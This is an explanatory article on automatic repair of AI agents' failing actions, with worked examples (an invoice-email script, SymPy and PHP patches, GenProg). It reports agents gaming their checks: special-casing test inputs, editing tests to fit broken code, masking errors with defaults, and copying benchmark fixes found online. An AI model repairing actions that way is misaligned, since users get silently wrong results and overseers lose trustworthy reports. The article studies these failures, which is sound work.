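# Automatic repair of agent actions that silently changes their intent

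## What automatic repair of an agent's action involves

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a code editor or a web service. An *action* is anything the agent submits for execution, whether a single tool call, a script, a change to existing code or a plan with many steps. Actions often fail, as when a script crashes, a web service rejects a request, or an edit in one file breaks a test in another. In automatic repair, a program, usually a language model, changes the failing action and runs it again without human involvement.

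Users are usually glad to have an agent's action repaired automatically. But a repaired action can run without any error yet no longer do what the user asked for, and people have much less reason to look into a job that finished than one that crashed.

Automatic repair is older than language models. GenProg, a research system from 2009, made small edits to a broken program, ran the program's tests on each edited version, and kept the versions that passed. Agents today follow much the same procedure, but they use language models, which are far more capable editors, and they repair much more than source code.

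### A script that crashes

In a hypothetical example, a company has a table of 1,000 unpaid invoices, each to a different customer. The owner asks an agent to email every customer whose invoice is over 30 days late. The agent writes a script that subtracts each due date from today's date, lists the customer if the result is more than 30 days, and emails everyone on the list at the end. Forty of the invoices have no due date. When the script reaches one of them, it has no date to subtract and crashes before sending any emails. Of the other 960 invoices, 120 are over 30 days late.

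The *intent* is the purpose behind the action. Here, the intent is to send a reminder to every customer who is more than 30 days late, and to nobody else.

A language model only produces text, so a separate program, the *harness*, has to pass the model's calls to the tools and return the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls and ends when the model returns a message with no further call.

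Bolin points out that the main product is often the code that the agent has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than that closing message. In the invoice example, the main product is a batch of emails, which nobody can take back, and the message might be only "Reminders sent."

### How a failure comes back

A tool call is a small structured record. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Handle tool calls*, uses a weather tool as its example. The call contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the inputs (San Francisco, degrees Celsius). The harness runs the tool and returns the result, "15 degrees", with the same identifier. If the tool fails, the harness returns the error text in the same place and sets an error flag.

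One of the sample errors is a missing location. Claude then calls the tool again with the missing information filled in. According to Anthropic, it makes two or three such corrections before apologising to the user. The record has no field for where the new value came from. The value may come from the user's request or be a likely guess, and the tool receives both in the same form.

This works only if the error text reaches the model, and at one time much of it didn't. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, the model can read tool errors and recover from them, but protocol errors stop at the harness, according to the protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*. An amendment to the standard gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejected dates in the past. When users of the coding tool Cursor gave only a day and a month, the model would fill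 in 2024. The booking tool rejected the request, the error stopped at the harness, and the model sent the same request three times. The amendment therefore turned every rejected input into an error that the model can read.

With the error message in its prompt, the model can correct the year. Repair works best in cases like this, where a user wouldn't want a flight for last spring, so the error makes the intended date clear.

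The invoice script gives the model much less information to work with. If the agent wrote it in Python, the error text would contain a line number and a type error, meaning that Python cannot subtract an empty value from a date. This would be accurate, but it would include nothing about customers or reminders. Failed tests are another common form of error report for code. A test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected.

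### The loop, and when it stops

Anthropic's guide to the agent loop gives an example of a complete repair. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. Claude runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and the tests, then edits the file. When it runs the tests again, all three pass. Claude reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends. In general, a repair has four steps: read the failure, change the action, run it again, and stop if it passes. If it fails again, the new error goes into the prompt and the cycle repeats.

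In that session the model ended the loop by writing a message instead of making another call. Developers can set a firmer condition for stopping. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that lets the user set a goal and a limit on tries, for example a score of at least 90 on a test of a web page and a limit of five tries. Whenever Claude is about to stop, a separate evaluator model compares the result with the goal and sends Claude back to work if the result falls short. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) describes VeriHarness, a system in which models only propose candidates, while validators outside the model control which candidate the loop accepts and how many tries it may use. Most harnesses can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, which limits the cost of a loop that never succeeds.

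Whichever arrangement the developer picks, an automatic signal determines whether a repair is good enough. This signal is the *check*, which researchers also call an oracle. It can be a whole suite of tests or just the absence of an error message. Suppose the check for the invoice script is only that it runs to the end without an error. The agent then has at least three possible repairs.

The repair can fill in a date. A common default is 1 January 1970, because many computer systems count time from that day. With that date, all 40 invoices appear to be more than 50 years late. The script sends 160 emails, including 40 to people the records don't show to be late.

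It can add a line that skips any invoice without a due date. The script then sends 120 emails, all justified. But a due date may be missing because a clerk forgot to type it, and if any of the 40 skipped customers is late, that customer gets no reminder and the owner doesn't find out.

Alternatively, the script can stop and report the missing dates. It checks for them before doing anything else, prints the 40 invoice numbers and ends with an error, without sending any email. The owner can then look up the dates and run it again.

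Filling in and skipping both end without an error, so both pass. Stopping does not. A loop with this check would accept either of the repairs that leave the owner ignorant of the 40 invoices, and it would send the repair that reports them back for another try. (What further tries do to the odds of a bad repair is a matter of its own, for later.)

### Passing, correct and silent

A *plausible repair* is one that passes the check, whether or not it is right. Filling in 1970 and skipping the gaps are both plausible here. Whether a repair is plausible depends as much on the check as on the repair. If the owner had supplied a test with one undated invoice and the rule that its customer must get no email, filling in 1970 would fail and skipping the gaps would still pass.

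A *correct repair* does what the user intended, including on inputs that the check does not cover. For the invoices, that means sending a reminder to every late customer among the 1,000 and to no one else. No repairer can write such a script from the table alone, because the 40 dates aren't in it. The repairer would have to find them elsewhere, perhaps in the original orders, or ask. Stopping to report the missing dates is not yet a correct repair, because the job is unfinished, but it preserves the intent and the owner learns exactly which dates to find.

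A *silent change* is a departure from the intent that raises no error and that the agent does not report. The 1970 repair is a clear case. Skipping the 40 invoices that have no due date is also a silent change if even one of those customers is late and the agent doesn't mention the skip. The same skipping script would not make a silent change if the agent ended with "Sent 120 reminders; skipped 40 invoices that have no due date". It is harder to say whether a reported skip still departs from what the owner meant, since the request never mentioned undated invoices.

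### Who makes the repair

In the loops described so far, the model that wrote the failing action also repairs it. The advantage is that the user's request is normally still in the prompt. But a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. The model could then be repairing an action whose exact purpose is no longer in its prompt.

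A second model can repair the call instead. Vercel, which publishes a toolkit for building agents, lets developers attach a repair function that catches an invalid tool call before it runs. Without one, the failed call goes back to the original model in the next step. Vercel offers the function to avoid cluttering the message history with these extra steps. The developer might send the call to a stronger model, along with the conversation so far, or to a model whose output must fit a fixed format.

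The second model is given very different amounts of information in different implementations. In one of Vercel's two worked examples, its prompt contains the tool's name, the rejected inputs, the format the tool accepts, and the instruction "Please fix the inputs," but not the user's request or the error message. The reply must also fit the tool's format. If the invoice agent had called a reminder tool and left a required due date blank, the second model would have to return some date, with no information from which to work out the right one. The other example includes the whole conversation and the error, so the model can at least use the user's request when making the repair.

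A separate repairer can also affect later tasks. *ACTIONENGINE* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that writes a complete program for a task and then runs it, normally without consulting the model at each step. When a step fails, a component called the Patcher takes over. If the code has an error, the Patcher edits the faulty block using the error trace and the state of the run. If a click found no button, it inspects the live page and finds the button again. The program then resumes from the repaired point. Repairs that concern only the current task stay with that task. Corrections to the agent's stored description of the website go into its memory and are reused in later tasks, so a mistaken correction could affect those tasks too. Zhong and colleagues switched the Patcher off when they measured the agent's success, so their results do not show how well it repairs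 failures during a task.

The remaining option is fixed code in the harness, with no model involved. *repair_tool_call* (2026), a function in a package for the programming language R, corrects the style of a tool's name, for example from "GetWeather" to "get_weather". If that doesn't help, it sends the call to a tool named "invalid", which handles such failures gracefully. Other harnesses have rules that turn text containing a list into an actual list, or wrap a single value as a list of one. Rules like these make the same change every time, and a developer can read them in advance, which isn't possible with a model's edits. But a fixed rule can still be harmful. For example, a developer could easily write one that replaces a missing date with 1 January 1970.

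### Where such loops run in 2026

Coding agents are the most familiar case. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as working in three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. The repair loop begins when verification fails, and a person doesn't have to start it. For example, Anthropic gives a sample command that makes Claude Code check a proposed code change every five minutes, respond to reviewers' comments and fix any failing automatic tests.

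Other products repair code that someone else wrote. Cursor's Bugbot reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and comments on the bugs it finds. In February 2026 the company added *Bugbot Autofix*, which starts a separate agent on its own machine to fix those bugs. The recommended setting in Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation puts the fixes on a new branch, a parallel copy of the code. Another setting pushes them directly to the author's branch, with at most three attempts per pull request to prevent an endless loop of reviews and fixes. Sonar, which sells code-quality tools, starts a new repair agent when further changes to a pull request fail its quality gate again. A person then reviews and merges the result.

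Security is the third field. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's agent for fixing vulnerabilities, which had by then contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. CodeMender repairs its own compilation errors and test failures as it works. It also uses a language model to check whether a changed function still does what it did before, and revises the change if the check finds a difference.

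Since July 2026, CodeMender has worked with OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs open-source programs on generated inputs until one causes a crash. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and the surrounding source code to CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a patch. The service covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs. A patch must compile, remove the crash and break none of the program's functional tests. These requirements are much stricter than those for the invoice script. During the beta, Google's engineers also review the proposed patches.

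## What it means for a repair to change the intent

Every successful repair changes what the program does on at least one input, so the standard for judging repairs has to specify which changes are allowed. Requiring the program to behave exactly as before works when a programmer is only tidying up code, but it can't work for a repair. The invoice script crashed on the undated invoices, and a version that behaved identically would crash on them too.

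Under a usable definition, a repair keeps the intent if it fixes the behaviour that was wrong and leaves the rest unchanged. Which behaviour was wrong depends on what somebody wanted, so comparing two versions of the code is not enough to tell whether a repair kept the intent.

A repair can change the intent by removing correct behaviour, for example if the invoice script stops emailing some late customers whose invoices had valid dates. It can also turn a visible failure into a wrong result, for example if the script dates an undated invoice to 1970 and sends the customer a reminder. A repair that still crashes on some of the undated invoices is incomplete, but it doesn't silently change the intent, because the owner can see the crash.

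Programs reject bad input on purpose, so an error is sometimes the right behaviour. A repairer that aims only to eliminate an error message may remove an error that somebody needed. In one bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, a single line of code produced both the error that users needed and the one that was the bug.

### SymPy: a patch that accepts too much

SymPy normally works expressions out as it builds them, and users can switch this off. One user reported that with evaluation off, SymPy would not create the ordinary point (1, 2). It stopped with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. The report is issue sympy-22714 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks from open-source Python projects that researchers use to test coding agents. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really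 Solved Correctly?*, compare the developers' fix with a patch from CodeStory, an automated tool, which had passed the benchmark's tests. In simplified form, each version refuses a point if its condition is true for any coordinate `a`:

```python
# Original
a.is_number and im(a)

# CodeStory's patch
evaluate and a.is_number and im(a)

# The developers' patch
a.is_number and im(a).is_zero is False
```

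Here `im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number it is 0, which Python treats as false, so the original check normally lets real points through. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(a)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever its value would have been. The check therefore rejected points with real coordinates.

The developers' patch checks whether SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is nonzero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the error in the bug report but also lets through points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

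| Coordinates | Evaluation | Original | CodeStory's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | On | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imaginary | On | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Real | Off | Rejects (the bug) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imaginary | Off | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects |

The benchmark's tests didn't catch the mistake in the last row. Wang, Pradel and Liu found it by having a language model write tests on which two patches give different results. The test creates a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, with evaluation off. The developers' patch raises an error. CodeStory's patch fixed the original bug but no longer raises that error, so it creates the invalid point.

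Patches of this shape are common. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch "Guard-and-Go" if it keeps logic the developers removed and adds a condition or bypass around it. Five models wrote patches for SWE-bench Verified, and a language model classified 29.0% of those that passed as Guard-and-Go. In the most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old code still runs for every other input. The paper doesn't count all of these as errors, since a patch that differs from the developers' may be a valid alternative.

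### PHP: a patch that rejects too much

The programming language PHP's `range()` function builds a list of the values between two endpoints, which may be of different types. In `range(9.9, '0')`, the first endpoint is a number and the second is text, and PHP should convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9.

PHP issue GH-13094 concerned a security flaw in this function. The call `range(9.9, [])`, which has an empty array as its second endpoint, crashed it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give a simplified version of the faulty code, shown here with new comments:

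```c
if (start_type >= IS_STRING || end_type >= IS_STRING) {
    /* Is this a mixed pair? */
    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING) {
        goto handle_numeric_inputs;
    }
    /* If not, read both endpoints as text. */
}
```

PHP has an internal number for each type, and the inner condition adds the numbers for the two endpoints. The sum doesn't reliably show whether both endpoints are strings, because a high number for one can offset a low number for the other. The function could therefore treat a mixed pair as two strings, and it crashed when it tried to read a value that wasn't a string.

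Le and colleagues describe two patches. The developers replaced the sum with a direct check for mixed types, so that such pairs go to the code for numbers. The other, more defensive patch checks the types again just before the function reads the text, and throws an error if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But with the defensive patch, `range(9.9, '0')` throws an error instead of returning a list.

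The developers also added a test that checks that `range(9.9, '0')` returns exactly the right list, and the defensive patch fails it. Le and colleagues call such a test a *developer's test* and use it as a stand-in for what the developers intended. It works well here because PHP is meant to accept mixed endpoints. But a developer's test could also be stricter than its purpose, for example by requiring one exact wording of an error message, and a patch might then fail for a reason no user cares about.

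The SymPy patch accepts something it should reject, and the defensive PHP patch does the opposite. Although rejecting too much may look like the safer mistake in a security fix, Le and colleagues argue that a fix that stops the known crash but breaks a small part of the feature is worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That seems too strong for this patch, which does stop the known crash. Some people who run PHP might well accept losing mixed endpoints for a while if they were told about it.

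### Whose intent?

In both examples, the standard is what the developers intended. An agent's action leaves more room for disagreement, because "intent" can mean the literal action the agent emitted, the purpose of whoever wrote the action, or the user's goal.

Suppose the agent misreads the owner's request and counts the 30 days from the invoice's issue date instead of its due date. It also misspells the column name in its script as `isue_date`. The table has an `issue_date` and a `due_date` but no `isue_date`, so the script crashes.

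The literal action can't succeed because it refers to a column that doesn't exist, but we can still measure how far a repair departs from it. By that measure, `issue_date` is the better repair because it adds only one letter. It also matches what the agent intended when it wrote the script. But the user's goal requires `due_date`. If customers have 30 days to pay, the script with the corrected spelling will send a reminder to somebody whose payment is one day late.

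The user's goal has to be the final standard, because the user asked for the work and has to live with the result. The other two senses are still used for practical reasons. The literal action is on record, so it is easy to compare with a repaired version, as studies of tool calls often do. The author's purpose is often all that a repairer can work out. In Vercel's shorter example, the second model never sees the user's request. With so little information, correcting the spelling to `issue_date` would be sensible, but it would also turn a harmless crash into a batch of wrong emails.

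### Do What I Mean

Programmers met this problem half a century ago in a facility called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman traces the idea to a Fortran compiler's error message in 1960, saying that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He wondered why a compiler that could recognise the mistake didn't just correct it and carry on.

Years later, he was working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled some letters. He realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. In 1970 he added DWIM to BBN Lisp, a programming system that later became Interlisp. DWIM dealt with a narrow part of the author's purpose, which was the word or bracket the author had meant to type.

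When Interlisp came to a name it didn't recognise, it called DWIM before reporting an error. DWIM looked for the closest match in a list of words that suited the context. *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of an early Interlisp manual, explains that a doubled letter or a swapped pair of letters didn't count as a difference. If two words were equally close, as CONS and COND were to CONZ, DWIM made no correction.

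*DWIM*, a chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, works through a function for computing factorials. The programmer who wrote it has misspelled two names, typed digits in place of two brackets and added an extra bracket. When the programmer runs the function on 3, five errors occur. DWIM corrects each one and prints what it has changed, and the function returns the right answer, 6.

Users could choose how freely DWIM made corrections. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections without asking. In CAUTIOUS mode, it asked first, but usually went ahead if the user didn't answer within a set time. Correcting one kind of bracket error required running part of the program a second time, and DWIM asked permission for that unless it could determine that a second run was safe. According to the manual, DWIM always informs the user of its corrections, but the manual's own list of rules includes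 a few small exceptions. For example, DWIM corrected a misplaced quotation mark without a message.

According to both manuals, a wrong correction by DWIM did no harm, because the program had already failed and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user could interrupt the program, undo the correction and make the right one by hand. The manuals allow for one exception, a wrong correction that starts destroying information before the user can stop it, but say this had not yet happened.

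The argument assumes that somebody is watching, but Teitelman recalls that users often started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made. They could still read the printed messages when they returned.

DWIM could get repairs wrong. *Medley for the Novice*, a primer for a later version of Interlisp, warns in "Medley Forgiveness" about names that contain a hyphen. If a user misused the name MY-FUNCTION, DWIM might read it as MY minus FUNCTION and rewrite the user's function to match. The primer's tone is cheerful, since the unwanted change at least draws attention to the mistake.

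A much worse correction appears in a well-known story. FOLDOC's *DWIM*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, reprints it from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Teitelman had supposedly added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre where he worked. A colleague typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the system displayed a message that it was assuming he meant `delete *` and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen.

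The evidence for this is thin. The entry has no date and doesn't name the colleague. An early text of the Jargon File and the 1983 version both define DWIM without telling the story, so somebody must have added it later. The 1983 version remarks only that when DWIM doesn't work, "anything can happen". Teitelman's history doesn't mention the story either. The manuals' statement that no such accident had occurred doesn't disprove the story, because it is about a command interpreter and may be newer than the manuals.

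Corderoy (2020), in *V9 shell*, a post to a mailing list on the history of Unix, repeated the story in support of Doug McIlroy's remark that "silent correction is a terrible idea", but his source was again the Jargon File. The story may be true, but for now it's only an anecdote. It also isn't a very good example of silent correction, because the system did report its guess, although this was of little use to the colleague because the deletion started straight away.

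### Three hard cases

The definition is easy to apply when everybody agrees on what was wrong, but harder when the request was vague. The owner of the invoice table never said what to do about missing due dates, so several outcomes are acceptable, such as looking up the dates, or skipping those customers and reporting it. In such cases it's better to treat the intent as a range of acceptable outcomes and to call a repair wrong only if its outcome falls outside that range.

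Wang, Pradel and Liu had the same difficulty when they examined a sample of passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They could call only 28.6% of these patches certainly incorrect. They also found that many task descriptions leave out details, and call for tools that detect and refine vague requests. A repairer that picks one reading of a vague request should at least report which one it picked, since the user may have meant another.

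A test can also be wrong. Suppose the owner's test requires a reminder for a customer who is exactly 30 days late, while the request says "more than 30 days". To pass that test, a repairer would have to break the rule in the request. Changing the test would probably serve the owner's goal, but the repairer should ask, because the mistake may be in the request. Benchmarks have had the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter the original SWE-bench, and they removed tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue.

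So an edited test is not in itself a sign of a bad repair. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 81.5% of agents' patches edit a test file, often in ways that a reviewer might welcome. To check the tests that agents added, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in patched programs. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%. But *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, has a category of failures that includes altering the tests to match a broken program. Whether an edit belongs in that category depends on whether the test or the program was wrong, and an edited line may look much the same either way.

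The remaining hard case is code whose author misunderstood the goal, like the agent that counted 30 days from the wrong date. If the repairer can see the owner's request, it should switch to `due_date`, even though this departs from what the first agent was trying to do. It should also report the switch, because part of the script may have relied on the old meaning, and the repairer may have misread the request. With older code, other programs may also have come to depend on the misunderstanding, so correcting it would break things that users rely on.

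### The kinds of change

A few kinds of edit cause most changes of intent. Le and colleagues mention three that satisfy a check without fixing the flaw: bypassing the code that crashes, disabling the feature, and adding a special case for the one input that triggers the crash. The table lists these and several others as they might appear in the invoice script. Nearly all of them are right in some circumstances, so a reviewer can't reject a repair based on its kind alone.

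| Kind of change | In the invoice script | When the same edit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a feature | List the late customers but never send the emails | The user wants the feature off |
| Muting a safety check | Turn off a confirmation step for batches of more than 100 emails | The user has decided to do without the check |
| Rejecting valid input | Refuse due dates such as "3 March" and accept only numerical ones | The program never had to accept that input |
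| Hiding an error behind a default value | Treat a missing due date as 1 January 1970 | The user chose the default |
| Special-casing the test | Skip invoice 417, the undated invoice that the test uses | Hardly ever |
| Editing the test | Raise the expected number of emails from 120 to 160 | The test contradicts the request |
| Changing more than the user asked | Fix the crash, and lower the limit from 30 days to 14 | The fix can't work without the extra change |

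The SymPy patch suppresses a check, and the defensive PHP patch rejects valid input. Some repairs combine several kinds. For instance, a script that catches every error and carries on hides the missing dates and would also hide a mail server failure.

Hiding errors seems to be getting more common in software generally. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a GitClear analysis of 623 million code changes, in which constructs that mask errors rose by 47% after 2023. AI coding tools spread over the same period, but the figure doesn't show how much of the rise they caused.

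Edits that go beyond the user's request range from a tidier comment to a new rule about who gets an email. The size of an edit is a poor guide to the harm it does. Lowering the limit from 30 days to 14 changes what the script does by editing a single number, while a hundred lines of new tests may not affect its behavior at all. *OmniCode* treats unrelated edits mainly as a problem of discipline, because they complicate review and can hide something the patch has broken.

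Some repairs fail because they change too little. *OmniCode* has a category for partial fixes, such as a patch that corrects a program's output in one file format but not another. It has another category for patches that treat a symptom, for instance by adjusting the output when the input was at fault. These failures don't always change the intent. The repair is merely unfinished if the second format still fails with an error. But a patch that only suppresses the error and leaves the output wrong removes the user's one sign of a problem.

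### Honest mistakes and gaming

A repairer can change the intent because it has misunderstood something or because it is *gaming* the check, which means deliberately satisfying the check without serving its purpose. CodeStory's patch could have resulted from either. The model may have believed that SymPy doesn't need to look for imaginary numbers when evaluation is off, or it may only have been trying to make the message go away. A special case for invoice 417 is stronger evidence of gaming, since it's hard to think of an honest reason for it.

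*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on honest mistakes. It examines the reasoning that four open-weight models wrote down while working on 100 software tasks each. A language model picked out each checkable claim about the task, and another agent compared the claims with the code and the task description. In one example, the program had a series of numbered email fields, and the agent claimed that the existing code already handled all of them when it handled only the first two. The agent's patch was incorrect, although nothing else about the way it worked looked wrong.

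Of the 188 incorrect patches, the researchers traced 127, about two thirds, to false claims like this one. They then tested the link by replaying each session with the claim corrected just before the agent submitted its patch. In 89.0% of cases, the agent then fixed that defect. This is good evidence that the false belief was at least part of the cause, since an agent trying to game the tests would have had less reason to use the correction. Most of these patches still failed overall, usually because they had other defects.

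In these tasks, the models were wrong about the requirements less often than about the existing program. At least 5.5% of their claims about the requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of their claims about how the program worked. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The third of patches that the researchers couldn't trace to a false claim may be due to other kinds of mistakes, gaming, or both.

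Whether a repair changes the intent doesn't depend on the agent's motive. A customer who gets an unjustified reminder is no better off if the agent meant well. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise describe what a patch does without guessing at what the model intended. The motive matters more for preventing the next bad repair, because supplying a missing fact can correct an honest mistake but won't stop an agent from gaming its check.

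Gaming a benchmark doesn't always change the intent, either. Le and colleagues saw agents with web access search for an issue's number, find the developers' fix and copy it word for word. Those agents cheated, but the programs they repaired did what the developers intended.

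## Why a repair that passes its check can be wrong

A repair loop that stops at the first repair to pass its check treats that repair as right because it passed. This inference assumes that the check captures the intent, so that a wrong repair would fail, and that the repairer does not search for whatever satisfies the check.

Most checks run a program on only a few inputs, so a pass is evidence about the other inputs rather than proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how the repair was produced. A pupil who correctly spells ten words from a list of 500 probably knows most of the list, unless the pupil saw those ten words beforehand. A pass is good evidence if a programmer understood the bug, fixed it and then ran the tests, but much weaker evidence if a program tried thousands of edits and kept the first one that passed.

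### What a check lets through

Researchers can test the first premise without a repairer. They list every possible repair for a task, work out which ones are wrong, and count how many of those pass the check.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs to programs that had to keep giving the same results after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Some upgrades change results without causing any error. For example, one makes a program print a task's priority as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH". Another makes Python's `sum()` slightly more accurate, so new totals no longer match those in a stored ledger. The researchers built each repair from a fixed set of code fragments, so they could run every combination and compare the results with hidden requirements.

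Checks on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The researchers then read the release note for the upgrade to choose one more input for each check, and the share of wrong repairs accepted fell to 6.5%. The stricter checks rejected only about 1% of the correct repairs.

These percentages depend on which fragments are on the menu. When the researchers added wrong fragments that matched the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of these harder-to-catch wrong repairs passed even with the extra input. The 41.0% figure is therefore not a general rate for software repairs, but the experiment does show that a check can miss a large share of wrong repairs because it lacks the input that matters.

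### GenProg and the missing test

The second premise has been doubtful since the start of automatic repair. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method behind GenProg. The method deletes, swaps and inserts statements, taking the inserted ones from elsewhere in the same program, and favours versions that pass more tests.

The first example in the GenProg paper is a function that prints the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, and then runs forever. One way to pass a test on 0 and 55 is to replace the function with two lines that print the second number and exit. For 1071 and 1029, this version prints 1029, but the right answer is 21. GenProg therefore needs tests of the behaviour that the repair should preserve, as well as the test that fails. With both, it finds a good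 repair that adds one exit instruction after the line that prints 55.

GenProg repaired ten C programs, each with one failing test and two to six tests for behaviour the repair had to preserve. Some of the repairs passed these tests but removed features the tests didn't cover. GenProg stopped an infinite loop in a code formatter by removing its handling of one kind of comment. It closed a security hole in a Tetris game by stopping the game from loading players' personal settings.

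The clearest case was a web server with a security flaw in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. When the tests included a POST request, GenProg fixed the flaw and kept the feature. When the researchers left that test out, GenProg disabled POST requests. Weimer and colleagues acknowledged that their method "aggressively prunes functionality" unless tests cover it. They considered disabling POST a reasonable quick fix, and an administrator under attack might agree.

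### The 2015 re-examination

A later evaluation reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches from that evaluation and those produced by two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only remove something |
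|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs. (Another 36 of the 105 turned out to be deliberate changes by the developers, with no bug to fix.)

The tools had accepted all of these patches, yet most gave wrong output on the inputs in their tests because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, normally 0 if all went well, and didn't check the image. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched copy of PHP. If a patch damaged PHP so badly that the script crashed, the test harness could count the result as a pass, because it ignored the part of the exit code that recorded the crash.

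Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting code or making the program return or exit early. According to Qi and colleagues, this often happened when one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made all the tests pass. In libtiff, a faulty check against oversized numbers sometimes rejected valid input. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

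The researchers then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Removing code is occasionally the right fix, which is why Kali found some correct patches, but it passed the tests mostly because they checked so little.

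Better tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but didn't help it find correct ones. The researchers corrected the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests to expose those too, it produced none. This is still an improvement for the user, because GenProg now fails visibly instead of returning a wrong patch that appears to work.

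Many of these test suites had worked well enough for their projects' own developers. Qi and colleagues say this is because human developers understand the wider program and want the patch to be correct. GenProg had no such understanding or intent and could judge a patch only by the tests.

### Overfitting

The usual name for this failure is *overfitting*, a term from machine learning. A repair overfits if it passes the tests in the check without fulfilling their purpose. Researchers measure overfitting by using one set of tests during the repair and keeping another set hidden until the end.

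*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, also 2015) tested automatic repair on 998 faulty programs by students in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and a tool generated most of the other from a model solution. When GenProg used the instructor's tests for repair, its median patch passed all of them but only 75% of the other set, which was hidden from it. GenProg produced better patches when it was given more of the tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break hidden tests than to fix them.

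One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version worked for most inputs but returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. This time GenProg used the generated tests, and one of its patches passed all six. The table compares the two versions on some inputs from both sets.

| Input | Median | Student's version | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
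| 2, 0, 1 (visible test) | 1 | No answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (hidden test) | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (hidden test) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 (hidden test) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patched function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The second number is smaller in only one of the six visible tests, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. The patch therefore passes all six, even though its rule makes no sense. It fails two of the seven hidden tests, one more than the student's version.

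The students also overfitted. They could submit their work as often as they liked and saw only how many of the instructor's tests it passed. Their fixes did not differ significantly from the tools' patches on the hidden tests. These were beginners' programs of about 20 lines, so the exact figures may not carry over to large software.

### How rare correct patches are

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how many wrong patches a repair tool must get past in large software. They studied two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 real bugs from GenProg's benchmark. A tool's search space for a bug is the set of all the edits the tool can make.

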